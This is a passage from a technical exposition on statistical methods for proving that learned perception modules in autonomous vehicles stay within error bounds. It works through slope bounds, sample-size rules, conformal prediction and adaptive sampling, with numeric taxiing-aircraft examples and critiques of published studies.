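To compare the three bounds, suppose the taxiing aircraft may stray 3 m from its planned state. The sampled errors are 0.4 m throughout the tube, but one image near the edge of the square has an error of 0.95 m. The constant bound must therefore be at least 0.95 m, and on a 1 m grid the engineer could prove only 0.95 + 0.1 = 1.05 m. The nearest-sample bound can be as high as 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.6 = 1.1 m, because the planned state may be 0.5 m from a sample, which adds 0.1 m, and the aircraft may be 3 m from the planned state,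 which adds 0.6 m. The local-maximum bound is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 m, and only this bound is within the tolerance. Chou and colleagues used the constant bound for a simulated quadrotor, the nearest-sample bound for a robot arm and the local-maximum bound for a car, whose tube could be wide.

### A flaw in the local-maximum bound

The local-maximum bound can be too low near an edge of the domain. The fixed buffer should be the slope bound times the covering radius, but Chou and colleagues multiply the slope bound by the radius of the largest empty ball that fits entirely inside the domain. For example, if the domain is the interval from 0 to 1 and the only sample is at 0.5, the largest empty ball inside the interval runs from 0 to 0.5 and has radius 0.25. But the point 0 is 0.5 from the sample, so the error there can rise by twice as much as the buffer allows. Knuth and colleagues define the same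 quantity as the true covering radius, so their inequality does not have this problem.

The difference can turn a failed proof into an apparent success. Suppose the aircraft can't safely taxi near the edge of the runway, so the outermost images on the 1 m grid lie 1.5 m inside the edges of the square. The largest sampled error is 0.8 m. The largest empty ball inside the square is 1.5 m wide, so its radius is 0.75 m, the buffer is 0.15 m, and the bound is 0.95 m, which seems to be within the tolerance. But states on the edge are 1.5 m from the nearest image, so the error there could be 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 m.

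The same problem can occur at the edge of a tube in the middle of the domain. In an example where position is the only dimension, images at 0.5 m and 1.5 m from the centreline have errors of 0.7 m and 0.9 m, and the tube runs from 0.45 m to 1.45 m. Only the image at 0.5 m lies inside the tube, so the local-maximum bound is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 m. If the error rises steadily between the two images, it reaches 0.89 m at the far edge of the tube, which exceeds the bound.

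The engineer can fix both problems by using the covering radius in the buffer and taking the largest error from the set of all images within one covering radius of the tube, including those just outside it. That set contains the nearest image to every state in the tube. In the position example, the set now includes the image at 1.5 m, and the bound becomes 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 m.

### Estimating the slope from data

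The steepest slope between any two samples is a natural estimate of the slope bound, but it is almost always too low because the samples rarely include the steepest pair of states. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, offers a way to estimate how much steeper the true maximum is. Knuth and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Draw a batch of random pairs of states. For each pair, divide the difference in error by the distance between the states, and keep the largest result in the batch.
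2. Repeat this for many batches to get a list of maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the list. This distribution has a finite upper limit, which serves as the estimate of the steepest slope.
4. Check the fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the fitted curve with the data. If the fit fails, report that there is no estimate.
5. Add a margin based on the standard error of the fitted limit and the desired confidence.

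For example, if the fitted limit is 0.17 with a standard error of 0.015, the margin for 97.5 percent confidence is 1.96 × 0.015 = 0.029. Adding this margin to the fitted limit gives a slope bound of 0.199, about the value assumed in the taxiing example.

The reverse Weibull distribution comes from a theorem that, as batches grow, the distribution of their maxima can approach only three families. The reverse Weibull is the one with a finite upper limit. Knuth and colleagues state that their confidence level is valid only in the limit of infinitely large batches, and Chou and colleagues say the same about their perception constants. With a finite batch, the 97.5 percent is an approximation of unknown accuracy. Passing the test in step 4 doesn't establish how accurate it is, because the test shows only that the available maxima are compatible with the fitted curve.

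The estimate can miss a small region where the error changes steeply. Suppose the only such region is a patch of 0.5 m by 0.5 m, perhaps where a painted marking disrupts the network's output. The patch fills 1/1,600 of the square, so both states of a random pair fall inside it with a probability of 1 in 2.56 million. With 50,000 pairs, the chance of including at least one such pair is only about 2 percent. A pair with one state in the patch and the other far away reveals little, because its slope is averaged over the long distance between them. The list of maxima could therefore fit the curve well and still give a slope bound that is much too low. Drawing pairs of nearby states makes steep slopes easier to detect, but some of those pairs must still land in the patch.

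The confidence level applies to the whole estimate, not to individual runs of the vehicle. Kazemi and colleagues, who also estimate a slope constant with extreme value theory, explain that if engineers repeated the entire procedure many times, the result would be valid over the whole state space in all but a small share of the repetitions. They contrast this with other statistical methods, which give a result that may always be wrong on a small part of the space. A valid slope bound can support the induction in a safety proof because it covers every step. If the bound is wrong, collecting more runs under the same conditions will not make the proof valid.

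Some proofs need several estimated constants. If three estimates are independent and each has 95 percent confidence, the probability that all three are correct is about 86 percent.

### When perception fails suddenly

Some perception modules have no useful slope bound. In one simulation by Chou and colleagues, a robot arm held a rubber duck in front of a camera, and a network estimated the duck's orientation. When the arm moved too close to the camera, the duck left the camera's view and the error rose sharply.

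A detector that loses its target can produce an even more abrupt change. For example, the taxiing module might have an error of 0.3 m while it can see the centreline, but 3 m when the line leaves the picture. If two images on either side of this boundary are 1 cm apart, the observed slope is 270 m per metre. If they are 1 mm apart, it is 2,700. The estimate grows without limit as the samples get closer, so no finite slope bound exists. Even a bound of 270 would be useless, because it would require images less than 1 cm apart to keep the possible rise below 1 m.

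Visual odometry estimates a camera's position by matching features in its image with features in stored images. Dean and colleagues acknowledge that the smoothness assumption may not hold when this matching fails. In their driving simulations, though, the error grew gradually with distance from the nearest training image, and their controller kept the car close enough to the data that they saw no such failures.

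If engineers can calculate where the target leaves the picture, they can divide the domain along that boundary, estimate a slope bound on the side where the target is visible, and treat the other side as unsafe. This works for a fixed camera and a painted line because their geometry is known. It is much harder when glare or worn paint makes the detector fail, because the boundary could be anywhere.

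Noise can also create false slopes. If two images of the same state give different errors, the slope calculation divides by zero, as Knuth and colleagues point out. Chou and colleagues assume noiseless training data to avoid this. If labels may be off by 0.1 m, label noise alone could make the errors for two taxiing images 1 cm apart differ by 0.2 m, a slope of 20. Using only pairs at least 2 m apart limits the false slope to 0.1 but can miss real changes over shorter distances.

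### Dividing the states into cells

Engineers can avoid slope bounds by dividing the domain into cells and measuring a conformance rate in each. Hsieh and colleagues did this for lane keeping in their 2022 study, using the same position and heading ranges as Astorga and colleagues. They divided the position range into 8 parts, each 0.3 m wide, and the heading range into 5, 10 or 20 parts. The finest partition had 160 cells, each covering 1.5 degrees of heading.

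In each cell, they fitted a linear formula for the network's average estimate, since the network was often biased in one direction. They then sized the cell's envelope by calculating how far an estimate could stray from this average before the controller might break the safety condition. Finally, they used images from different roads and lighting conditions to measure how many of the network's estimates fell inside the envelope.

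Smaller cells gave higher conformance rates, and several cells in the finest partition exceeded 90 percent. One reason is that a straight line fits the network's behaviour better over a short range. The other is that the most demanding state in a cell determines the size of the cell's envelope. After a split, the half without that state can have a larger envelope.

Each cell had at least 300 test images, which comes to 48,000 for the 160 cells of the finest partition. With 90 percent confidence, the true conformance rate in any one cell is no more than 6.2 percentage points below the measured rate. For the same confidence in all 160 cells at once, the margin would have to be about 11 points. Both margins apply to the conformance rate and do not limit the largest error.

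Hsieh and colleagues warn that the number of grid cells can grow exponentially with the number of perceived variables. Instead of a grid, they divided their domain into four quadrants and eight bands, which gives 32 cells. Each band contains states with a similar tracking error, a combined measure of the distance from the lane centre and the heading error. With six variables, the same approach would give 512 cells (64 sectors times eight bands), whereas a grid with eight parts per axis would have 262,144. However, each cell is large and may contain very different states, such as a car near the lane edge and one in the middle pointing sideways.

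### What each dimension costs

The 1 m grid in the taxiing example has 20 points along each axis. Each additional state variable with the same range and spacing multiplies the number of images by 20. The table shows the total number of images and how long a simulator would take to render them at 1,000 images per second.

| State variables | Images | Rendering time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 0.4 seconds |
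| 3 | 8,000 | 8 seconds |
| 4 | 160,000 | 2.7 minutes |
| 6 | 64 million | 18 hours |
| 8 | 25.6 billion | 10 months |
| 12 | 4.1 × 10¹⁵ | 130,000 years |

This exponential growth is known as the curse of dimensionality. Collecting 64 million images is feasible in a simulator but not on a real runway, and collecting 4.1 × 10¹⁵ is infeasible even in a simulator. Arranging the images more cleverly would not help, because each one still covers only one cell's worth of volume. By the cell argument above, random sampling needs about 57 times as many images as a grid in two dimensions and about 1,900 times as many in six.

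Leaving out variables that do not affect the error reduces the exponent, and engineers can also use fewer levels per axis. If the taxiing module's sampled errors never exceed 0.5 m, images can be 5 m apart, which means four levels per axis instead of 20. Six variables then require 4,096 images and twelve require about 17 million. Halving the slope bound has a similar effect because it doubles the allowed spacing, which halves the number of images once for each dimension. In high dimensions, a more accurate module or a more tolerant controller can therefore save far more images than in the two-variable example.

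Even a large data set can cover many dimensions thinly. For a simulated car, Chou and colleagues drew 250,000 samples over eight dimensions: two for position, one for heading and five for the sideways positions of obstacles. A grid with five levels per dimension would have 390,625 points, so their data set is equivalent to fewer than five levels per dimension. The buffer could still be small because they estimated a slope of only 0.024. Multiplying that slope by 0.69, their estimate of the radius of the largest empty ball, gives a buffer of about 0.017.

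That radius is too large under their own definition, because each obstacle axis has a length of 1 and a ball that fits inside the domain can't have a radius above 0.5. Their estimation method deliberately overestimates, which may explain the excess. But 0.69 is probably still below the true covering radius. An eight-dimensional box has 256 corners, and only 1/256 of the ball around a corner lies inside the box. With 250,000 uniform samples, a corner has on average only 1.4 samples within a distance of 0.69, and about 60 of the corners would have none. Even doubling the radius would add only 0.017 to the bound in this case, but it would add 0.14 with the taxiing example's slope of 0.2.

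### Driving a vehicle to evenly spread states

Engineers have to drive a real vehicle to each state they want to sample, and its dynamics limit how it can get there. Dean and Recht describe a way to collect evenly spread images from a system with known linear dynamics:

1. Reset the system to a state near its usual starting point.
2. Choose a target at random from the region to be sampled.
3. Calculate a sequence of commands that would bring the system to the target. For a system with n state variables, n steps are enough.
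4. Apply the commands while a feedback controller, using a simple but noisy sensor, corrects for the unknown starting state.
5. Record the image at the last step, with the noisy sensor's reading as its label, and start again.

The targets need to cover only the variables that affect the image, which may be fewer than n. If a full reset is impractical, the engineers can let the feedback controller bring the system back to its starting area.

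The starting state and the sensor noise push the system off its targets by a limited amount, so Dean and Recht choose targets from a region with √2 times the radius of the one they want to cover. The larger region also provides images from beyond the edge, so states on the boundary have neighbours on every side. It has twice the area in two dimensions and eight times the volume in six.

They train their label-averaging perception method on these images. If the method averages only very similar images, there are too few to cancel out the label noise. If it includes less similar images, their true positions are further from the correct one. With the best compromise, the error shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(p+4)), apart from logarithmic factors, where T is the number of images and p is the number of measured dimensions.

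Under this rate, halving the error in p dimensions takes about 2^(p+4) times as many images, which is 64 times as many for two dimensions, 1,024 for six and 65,536 for twelve. Halving the possible rise between images on a two-dimensional grid takes only four times as many. However, the grid calculation assumes exact labels and checks a finished module, while Dean and Recht's method has to learn from noisy labels.

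Part of the difference also comes from their proof, which uses a lower limit on the number of similar images that grows only with the square root of T. In an evenly spread data set, the actual number should grow in proportion to T. Using the actual number in the same error formula would reduce the factor to about 2^(p+2), or 16 for two dimensions, but the factor would still double with each added dimension.

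## What a number of random samples guarantees

The number of images needed to cover a region grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Engineers can avoid this growth by accepting a weaker guarantee, which limits how often the module's estimate leaves the envelope rather than the error at every state. A short formula gives the number of random samples this guarantee requires.

### The sample-size rule

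Suppose an engineer has an envelope and draws n independent random cases, each consisting of a state and an environment. Let p be the true conformance rate, and let p̂ be the fraction of the n cases in which the module's estimate lies inside the envelope. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities between 0 and 1, limits the chance that the measured rate is too high by ε or more:

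P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

The engineer wants this chance to be at most some small number δ. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and taking logarithms gives 2nε² = ln(1/δ), so

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

A gap of 1 percentage point (ε = 0.01) with 99.9 percent confidence (δ = 0.001) requires ln(1,000) / 0.0002, or 34,539 samples after rounding up. If 92 percent of them conform, the engineer can say with 99.9 percent confidence that the true rate is at least 91 percent. For a gap of 2 points and 99 percent confidence, the formula gives 5,756.46. Li and colleagues used 5,756 as the minimum for their racing drone, although the minimum should strictly be 5,757.

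| Gap | Samples for 99% confidence | Samples for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 922 | 1,382 |
| 2 points | 5,757 | 8,635 |
| 1 point | 23,026 | 34,539 |
| 0.1 points | 2,302,586 | 3,453,878 |

Cutting the risk of a wrong answer from 1 percent to 0.1 percent takes only 1.5 times as many samples, but making the gap ten times smaller takes 100 times as many.

An engineer who expects no failures needs far fewer samples. If the true conformance rate were 99 percent or lower, the chance that n random cases all conform would be at most 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 0.1 percent at n = 688. So 688 samples without a failure support the same claim for which Hoeffding's inequality requires 34,539 samples with a measured rate of 100 percent. Hoeffding's inequality requires more because it holds for every possible rate, including 50 percent, where chance variation is greatest.

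### A fraction of cases, not every place

The formula does not include the number of state variables, so the same 34,539 samples are enough for the taxiing aircraft, which has two variables, and the drone, which has 12. A grid with 20 levels per axis would need 4.1 × 10¹⁵ images for the drone. Similarly, the accuracy of an opinion poll depends on how many people the pollsters question, not on the size of the country, but pollsters cannot tell from the results what any particular person thinks.

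The failures may therefore all lie in one place. In the taxiing example, 1 percent of the 400 m² square is 4 m², which corresponds to a patch 2 m wide in position and 6 degrees wide in heading. Suppose this patch is at the centre of the square, within 1 m of the centreline and 3 degrees of straight ahead. The controller steers the aircraft there from every starting state, so every run enters the patch and may spend most of its time inside it. If the module leaves its envelope everywhere in the patch and nowhere else, the conformance rate over the square is 99 percent, but the safety proof covers none of the runs.

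About 345 of the 34,539 images would land in this patch and all of them would fail, so a plot of the failures would show a solid block. Engineers should therefore look at where the failures occur as well as how many there are. The samples could still miss a smaller patch. One that fills 0.02 percent of the square, about 0.28 m by 0.85 degrees, has a 0.1 percent chance of containing no images.

### Fitting an envelope and testing it

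The rule takes the envelope as given. To build one with a chosen conformance rate, Li and colleagues use a procedure called LearnContract, which they also applied to automated landing. The engineer chooses a region of states, a set of environments, a target rate, a gap ε and a risk δ. The procedure then has five steps:

1. Calculate n from the sample-size rule.
2. Draw n random states and environments, and run the module on each.
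3. Use ordinary regression to fit a function that predicts the module's estimate from the true state. This function is the centre of the envelope.
4. Measure how far each actual estimate lies from the centre.
5. Use quantile regression to fit a second function, the radius, so that the fraction of these distances below it equals the target rate plus ε.

At each state x, the envelope M(x) is a ball with this centre and radius. Fitting the centre separately removes any consistent bias. If the module always places the aircraft 0.3 m too far to the left, the centre shifts 0.3 m to the left, and the radius needs to cover only the remaining scatter.

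Quantile regression penalises points above and below the curve unequally. For a fraction of 91 percent, the penalty is 0.91 per metre for each point above the curve and 0.09 per metre for each point below. Raising the curve slightly reduces the penalty at a rate of 0.91 for each point above it and increases it at a rate of 0.09 for each point below. The total penalty is lowest when these effects balance, with 9 percent of the points above the curve and 91 percent below.

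If the data already exist, the engineer can use the same rule to calculate the gap from the number of samples. The 10,000 images in Katz and colleagues' taxiing benchmark would give a gap of 1.9 points at 99.9 percent confidence, so an envelope with a target of 90 percent would have to contain 91.9 percent of the estimates.

This reasoning is flawed because Hoeffding's inequality applies to an envelope that the engineer fixed before drawing the samples, but LearnContract fits the envelope to the same samples that it uses to measure conformance. In an extreme case, an envelope could contain exactly the observed estimate at each sampled state and nothing at any other state. Its measured conformance would be 100 percent, but its true conformance would be zero, because a new random state almost never coincides with a sampled one. An envelope with only a few coefficients cannot fit each sample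 separately like this, so LearnContract's measured rates are probably close to the truth, although the inequality does not prove that they are.

The simplest remedy is to fit the envelope on one set of samples and measure its conformance on another. The inequality then holds exactly as stated, but this requires a second set of images.

The alternative is a stronger theorem that covers every envelope the fit could have produced. If there are K possible envelopes, the chance that at least one of them looks better than it is by ε or more is at most K times the chance for a single envelope. The rule becomes n = ln(K/δ)/(2ε²). An envelope with six coefficients, each limited to ten values, has a million possible forms, and the 1-point gap at 99.9 percent confidence then takes 103,617 samples, three times as many as before. If the coefficients can take any value, a more general measure of complexity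 replaces ln K. *Gaussian Mixture-Based Inverse Perception Contract for Uncertainty-Aware Robot Navigation* (Du, Kim and Lyu, 2026) includes such a term in a guarantee for a neural network that predicts where obstacles may be. Its constant is unspecified, so the theorem shows how the gap shrinks with more data but does not give a sample size.

Repeated fitting needs a correction too. In the drone study, the algorithm narrowed the set of environments 23 times and learned a new envelope each time, for a total of 24 including the first. With a 1 percent risk for each, the chance that at least one has a misleading conformance rate may be as high as 24 percent, even if every envelope has its own test samples. The algorithm also stops at the first envelope that yields a proof, which favours envelopes that are too narrow. Dividing δ by 24 solves this problem but raises the number of samples needed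 per envelope from 5,757 to 9,730.

### From single images to whole runs

Even with a high conformance rate for single images, few runs can be free of failures. If each step conforms with 90 percent probability, independently of the others, a run of 100 steps conforms throughout with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000.

Real steps are not independent, because successive images show almost the same scene from almost the same place. An estimate that is wrong at one step will probably be wrong at the next. If a module fails only when the sun is low, and the sun is low throughout 10 percent of runs, the other 90 percent of runs conform from start to finish. If it instead fails only over a stretch of faded paint that takes up 10 percent of every run, no run conforms. The rate per image is 90 percent in both cases.

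The union bound guarantees that the chance of at least one failure in a run is no more than the sum of the chances at each step, however failures cluster. A failure rate of at most 0.05 percent per step is therefore enough for 95 percent of 100-step runs to conform throughout. About 13,800 random images without a failure would establish this rate with 99.9 percent confidence, provided that they come from the same distribution as the images in a run.

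Clustering also reduces the value of the images as evidence. The 20 test flights of Li and colleagues' drone had a conformance rate of 93.6 percent. Each flight produced many images, but only the flights were independent. Hoeffding's inequality also holds for averages, so an engineer can treat each flight's conformance rate as one sample. With n = 20, the gap at 99 percent confidence is 34 points, so the flights guarantee a rate of only about 60 percent. The true rate is probably much higher than 20 flights can guarantee.

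### Conformal prediction

Both problems disappear if engineers treat each run as a single sample. Conformal prediction is a method for turning a list of past errors into a bound on the next one, and for whole runs it works like this:

1. Record N runs from random starting states, using the controller that the vehicle will have in operation.
2. From each run, keep only the largest perception error. This is the run's score.
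3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. For a coverage of 1 − α, multiply N + 1 by 1 − α, round up to a whole number k, and use the k-th smallest score as the bound.

With 99 runs and a coverage of 95 percent, k is 0.95 × 100 = 95. If a new run comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. So with probability 95 percent, it ranks among the lowest 95 and does not exceed the 95th smallest recorded score. This argument works for any distribution of errors. The runs need not be independent, but they must be exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely.

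The errors within a run may depend on each other in any way, because the calculation uses one number for the whole run. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) makes this point about errors in state estimates, which may depend on everything that happened earlier in the run. The method therefore also suits modules with memory, such as the drone's particle filter. The bound holds at all the recorded steps at once, so the safety induction can use it from the first step to the last. As a result, a new run from a random starting state stays inside the computed reachable set with a probability of at least 95 percent.

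Calibrating on single steps requires a stronger assumption. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) controls robots through a learned model of compressed camera images and calibrates the model's error on individual transitions. Its guarantee requires the errors during closed-loop operation to be exchangeable with those in the calibration data. This may not hold if the controller takes the robot to different places.

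Another option is to calibrate each time step separately and combine the results with the union bound. For 95 percent coverage over 90 steps, each step needs 99.94 percent coverage. With fewer than 1,799 runs, the rank k exceeds N and the bound is infinite. With one score per run, 19 runs are enough. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) describes the union bound as one way to cover a whole run and also discusses a more efficient bound for the complete time series.

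The 95 percent is an average over the calibration sets that the engineer might have drawn, so the coverage from any one set can be lower, especially if the set is small. With 19 runs, the bound is the largest of the 19 scores, and there is a 13.5 percent chance that it covers fewer than 90 percent of future runs. With 999 runs, the actual coverage is usually within about 1.4 points of 95 percent.

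The coverage guarantee is also an average over runs. If few runs start near the edge of the runway, the bound could fail on most of those and still hold on 95 percent of all runs. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* bases its safety result on a stronger condition, that the coverage holds for every fixed starting state. Ordinary conformal prediction does not guarantee this.

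Exchangeability can fail even when the vehicle and the weather stay the same. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) calibrates the predicted motion for a complete plan, but its planner chooses one plan from many candidates. Even if each of 50 candidates has only a 5 percent chance that its error exceeds the bound, a planner looking for safe plans may favour the candidates whose predictions are too optimistic. The paper therefore notes that the guarantee applies to the chosen plan only under the extra assumption that this plan is exchangeable with the calibration data.

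### Separate bounds for separate regions

A single bound for the whole run has to be large enough for the places where perception is worst. Geng and colleagues get smaller bounds by dividing the state space into regions and using conformal prediction to bound each one separately. A run's score in a region is its largest error there. If the risks of exceeding the regional bounds add up to 5 percent, the union bound guarantees that at least 95 percent of runs stay within all of them. An earlier version of the method, in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025), gives every region an equal share of the risk. The later version can also divide the risk unequally.

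A genetic algorithm sets where to cut the state space into box-shaped regions. It starts with 1,000 random sets of cuts, keeps the better half, and replaces the rest with combinations and random variations of the survivors. It repeats this for 100 generations. A set of cuts scores well if the bounds are small in the regions that the vehicle visits often and early in its runs. Early errors matter more because the computed reachable sets keep growing from them.

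The main test was Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car is too weak to drive straight up a hill and must first roll back to gain momentum. A network estimates the car's position from an image. Geng and colleagues recorded 4,000 runs of 90 steps, with a blur on the images that was not in the network's training data. The theory requires the regions to be fixed before calibration, so they used 500 runs to choose the regions, another 1,500 to calculate the bounds and the remaining 2,000 for testing. They compared the results with an existing method in which the bound depends on the time step instead of the state. In the table, the total size is the sum of the widths of the reachable sets over the 90 steps, and each region has an equal share of the risk.

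| Bounds | Total size | Largest set | Test runs within bounds | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 regions | 9.845 | 0.456 | 95.1% | 116 hours |
| 4 regions | 5.266 | 0.168 | 95.4% | 107 hours |
| 7 regions | 4.360 | 0.115 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Best time-based result | 5.508 | 0.177 | 94.2% | 48 hours |

With seven regions, the total size was 21 percent smaller than with the best time-based bounds, but the calculation took five times as long. When a reachable set crosses a boundary between regions, the software has to follow each part separately. Using two regions gave much worse results than time-based bounds.

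Where the regions are divided matters as much as how many there are. When Waite and colleagues divided the positions into regions of equal width, the largest reachable set measured 0.230 with four regions but 0.520 with five. With seven equal regions it measured 0.203, compared with 0.115 for seven optimised regions.

The gain was much smaller for a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using a laser scanner. The total area of the reachable sets was 2.456 m² with nine regions and 2.469 m² with time-based bounds. The proven distance from the walls was slightly larger with the regional bounds, 20.95 cm instead of 19.99 cm at best. The regional bounds contained 97.5 percent of the test runs when the target was 95 percent, so they were wider than necessary. Geng and colleagues think the union bound over regions is the likely cause.

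### Small regions and few samples

Using more regions lets the bounds follow the error more closely, but leaves less data for each region. If a 5 percent risk is split equally among seven regions, each region needs a coverage of 99.3 percent, and its bound is infinite unless at least 139 calibration runs pass through it. Geng and colleagues designed their search to avoid regions with too little data.

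*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) identifies two kinds of uncertainty when a model divides the states into cells. Limited data leave the detection rate in each cell uncertain, and the rate may also vary within the cell. Smaller cells reduce the variation but leave less data in each. The paper uses confidence intervals to account for the limited data and logistic regression to estimate how the rate changes across a cell.

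In the taxiing example, the data quickly become too sparse as the square is divided into more cells. Suppose the engineer makes the cells equal in size and spreads the 34,539 random images evenly among them. The last column bounds the gap between the measured and true conformance rates for all the cells at once, with 99.9 percent confidence.

| Cells | Size of each cell | Images per cell | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
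| 1 | 20 m by 60° | 34,539 | 1.0 points |
| 4 | 10 m by 30° | 8,635 | 2.2 points |
| 25 | 4 m by 12° | 1,382 | 6.1 points |
| 100 | 2 m by 6° | 345 | 12.9 points |
| 400 | 1 m by 3° | 86 | 27 points |

With 100 cells, averaging would no longer conceal the failing patch at the centre of the square. The patch would cover a quarter of each of the four cells that meet there, so the measured conformance in those cells would be only about 75 percent. To reduce the gap to 1 percentage point in all 100 cells, the engineer would need 57,565 images per cell, or 5.8 million in total. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so requiring a guarantee for each small region removes the advantage that made random sampling attractive.

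### How much a reported coverage rate proves

These rules help to judge published results. In VISION-SLS, Leeman and colleagues found that the coverage of the simulated car's error bound levelled off at 99 percent once they fitted the bound to 500 images. Their fitting method may explain this, because it minimises the height of the bound plus a penalty for every error above it. Apart from a term that keeps the bound smooth, this is another form of quantile regression. With a penalty weight of 100, for example, the best fit leaves about 1 percent of the errors above the bound, however many images there are.

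Five of the 500 random test states fell outside the bound, so the measured coverage was 99 percent. With 99 percent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that the true coverage is at least 92.2 percent. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution raises this to 97.4 percent, so it is the better choice when coverage is close to 100 percent.

The car's plan had 30 steps. If 1 percent of estimates exceed the bound at each step, up to 30 percent of runs could exceed it at least once. Only 1.6 percent of the simulated runs broke a constraint, so if violations of the bound were that common, most of them did not lead to a broken constraint.

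The office robot's perception network was trained on the 1,096 labelled images, so they do not count as a test of its error bound. The 99.8 percent coverage along the robot's path is a rate per image, so up to 12 percent of 60-step runs could exceed the bound at least once. All three real runs succeeded, but a robot that failed 63 percent of the time would still succeed three times in a row about 5 percent of the time.

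Du and colleagues state their guarantee for whole trials. Their inverse contract maps what a robot perceives to a set of places where obstacles may really be, represented as several overlapping ellipses. They treat randomly generated trials as independent but allow the steps within a trial to depend on each other. Because they average the loss over the steps of each trial, the guarantee only limits how much the ellipses miss on average. A robot could lose sight of a sofa for 5 steps out of 500, hit it, and still have a small average loss.

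In their simulated tests with a chair and a sofa, the ellipses contained 99.5 percent of the obstacle points, but the robot reached its goal without a collision in only 88 percent of 50 trials. Some of the failed trials may have run out of time. They measured the 99.5 percent in 20 separate trials. At 99 percent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality leaves a gap of 34 percentage points for that many trials, as it did for the drone's 20 flights. Conformal prediction would make better use of so few trials. If the engineer scores each trial by its worst step, 20 trials are just enough for a bound with 95 percent coverage, and the bound is the worst miss in any trial.

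## Placing new samples where earlier ones leave doubt

Grids and random sampling spread images over the whole domain, so many images are taken where earlier ones already showed that perception is good. Adaptive sampling uses the errors measured so far to decide where to take the next images. This can make most of the images unnecessary, but it also changes which guarantees the remaining ones support.

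### Splitting the doubtful cells

The simplest adaptive method needs only a slope bound:

1. Divide the domain into large cells and take an image at the centre of each.
2. To each measured error, add the slope bound times the distance from the centre to the farthest point of the cell. The sum limits the error over the whole cell.
3. Accept every cell whose limit is within the tolerance.
4. If a measured error is itself above the tolerance, stop. The module breaks the envelope there, so the engineer must improve the module, widen the envelope or remove the region from the domain.
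5. Split the remaining cells, take an image at the centre of each new cell and return to step 2.

In the taxiing example, a 5 by 5 grid has cells 4 m wide. Every point in a cell is within 2 m of the centre, so the error can rise by up to 0.4 m, and a cell passes if its sampled error is at most 0.6 m. Suppose three of the 25 cells fail. Splitting each of them into 16 gives 48 cells that are 1 m wide, in which the error can rise by only 0.1 m. If none of the new sampled errors exceeds 0.9 m, the proof is complete with 25 + 48 = 73 images instead of 400.

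Other ways of splitting can take fewer images. Splitting each of the three cells into four takes 12 images and settles any new cell with an error of up to 0.8 m. If fewer than nine of the 12 new cells then need a second split, the total is below 73 images. Splitting each of the three cells into nine takes only 24 new images, because the old image remains the centre of the middle cell. The total is then 49, provided that no error exceeds 0.86 m.

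Cells where the error is close to the limit must be split further, which takes more samples. If the true error never exceeds 0.95 m, every cell passes once it is 0.5 m wide, but an error of 0.99 m may require cells of 0.1 m. *A Hough transform approach to safety-aware scalar field mapping using Gaussian Processes* (2026) addresses a similar difficulty by guaranteeing eventual certification only for points that are below the limit by some margin. The engineer should set a smallest cell size and treat any cell that still fails at that size as unproven.

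### If the slope bound is too low

Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Level Set Approximation*, analyse a closely related method, which halves the cells along every axis and discards those where the function cannot equal the limit. They prove that it never discards a point where the function equals the limit, but they assume a known bound on the function's slope.

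If that bound is too low, the large accepted cells are the most likely to have been wrongly accepted. Suppose the error can change by 0.4 m per metre, twice the assumed value. In a 1 m cell accepted with a sampled error of 0.9 m, the error could reach 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.1 m. In a 4 m cell accepted at 0.6 m, it could reach 0.6 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 m. The 22 large cells cover 88 percent of the square with one image each, where the full grid would have used 352 images, and the procedure never samples them again.

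The adaptive images are also poorly suited to estimating the slope bound. Knuth and colleagues accept training data from any source but require independent random samples to estimate the slope. Of the 73 taxiing images, 51 lie in 12 percent of the square, so an estimate based on them would mostly describe that part. A better check is to take extra images at random inside the accepted cells. If the error in one of them differs from the error at the cell's centre by more than 0.2 m per metre of distance, the bound is too low.

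### Predicting the error with a Gaussian process

Cell splitting treats every unsampled state as if the error rose towards it as steeply as the slope bound allows. A Gaussian process instead predicts the most likely error at each state, along with a standard deviation that shows how uncertain the prediction is. It assumes that nearby states have similar errors. A common choice for the correlation between the errors at two states a distance d apart is

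k = e^(−d²/(2ℓ²))

where ℓ is the length scale. A larger ℓ means that the error varies more smoothly.

Suppose the engineer assumes in advance that the error is typically 0.5 m, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, and that ℓ is 4 m. One image then gives an error of 0.8 m. At a state that differs only in position, the predicted error becomes 0.5 + k × (0.8 − 0.5), and the standard deviation becomes 0.3 × √(1 − k²).

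| Distance from the image | Predicted error | Standard deviation | Prediction plus two standard deviations | Chance of exceeding 1.0 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.79 m | 0.07 m | 0.94 m | 0.2% |
| 2 m | 0.76 m | 0.14 m | 1.05 m | 4.8% |
| 8 m | 0.54 m | 0.30 m | 1.14 m | 6.1% |

The state 8 m away has the lowest predicted error but the highest chance of exceeding the limit, because the image reveals little about it.

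Level-set estimation means finding where a function lies above or below a limit with as few measurements as possible. The engineer draws a confidence band around each prediction, for example two standard deviations on either side. A state counts as good if its whole band is below the limit, bad if the whole band is above it, and undecided if the band contains the limit. In the table, only the state 1 m away counts as good.

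### Choosing the next sample

Several rules use these predictions to choose the next state:

- **Maximum uncertainty** takes the state with the largest standard deviation. As *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) points out, this ignores the limit, so it spends images on states that are uncertain but almost certainly good.
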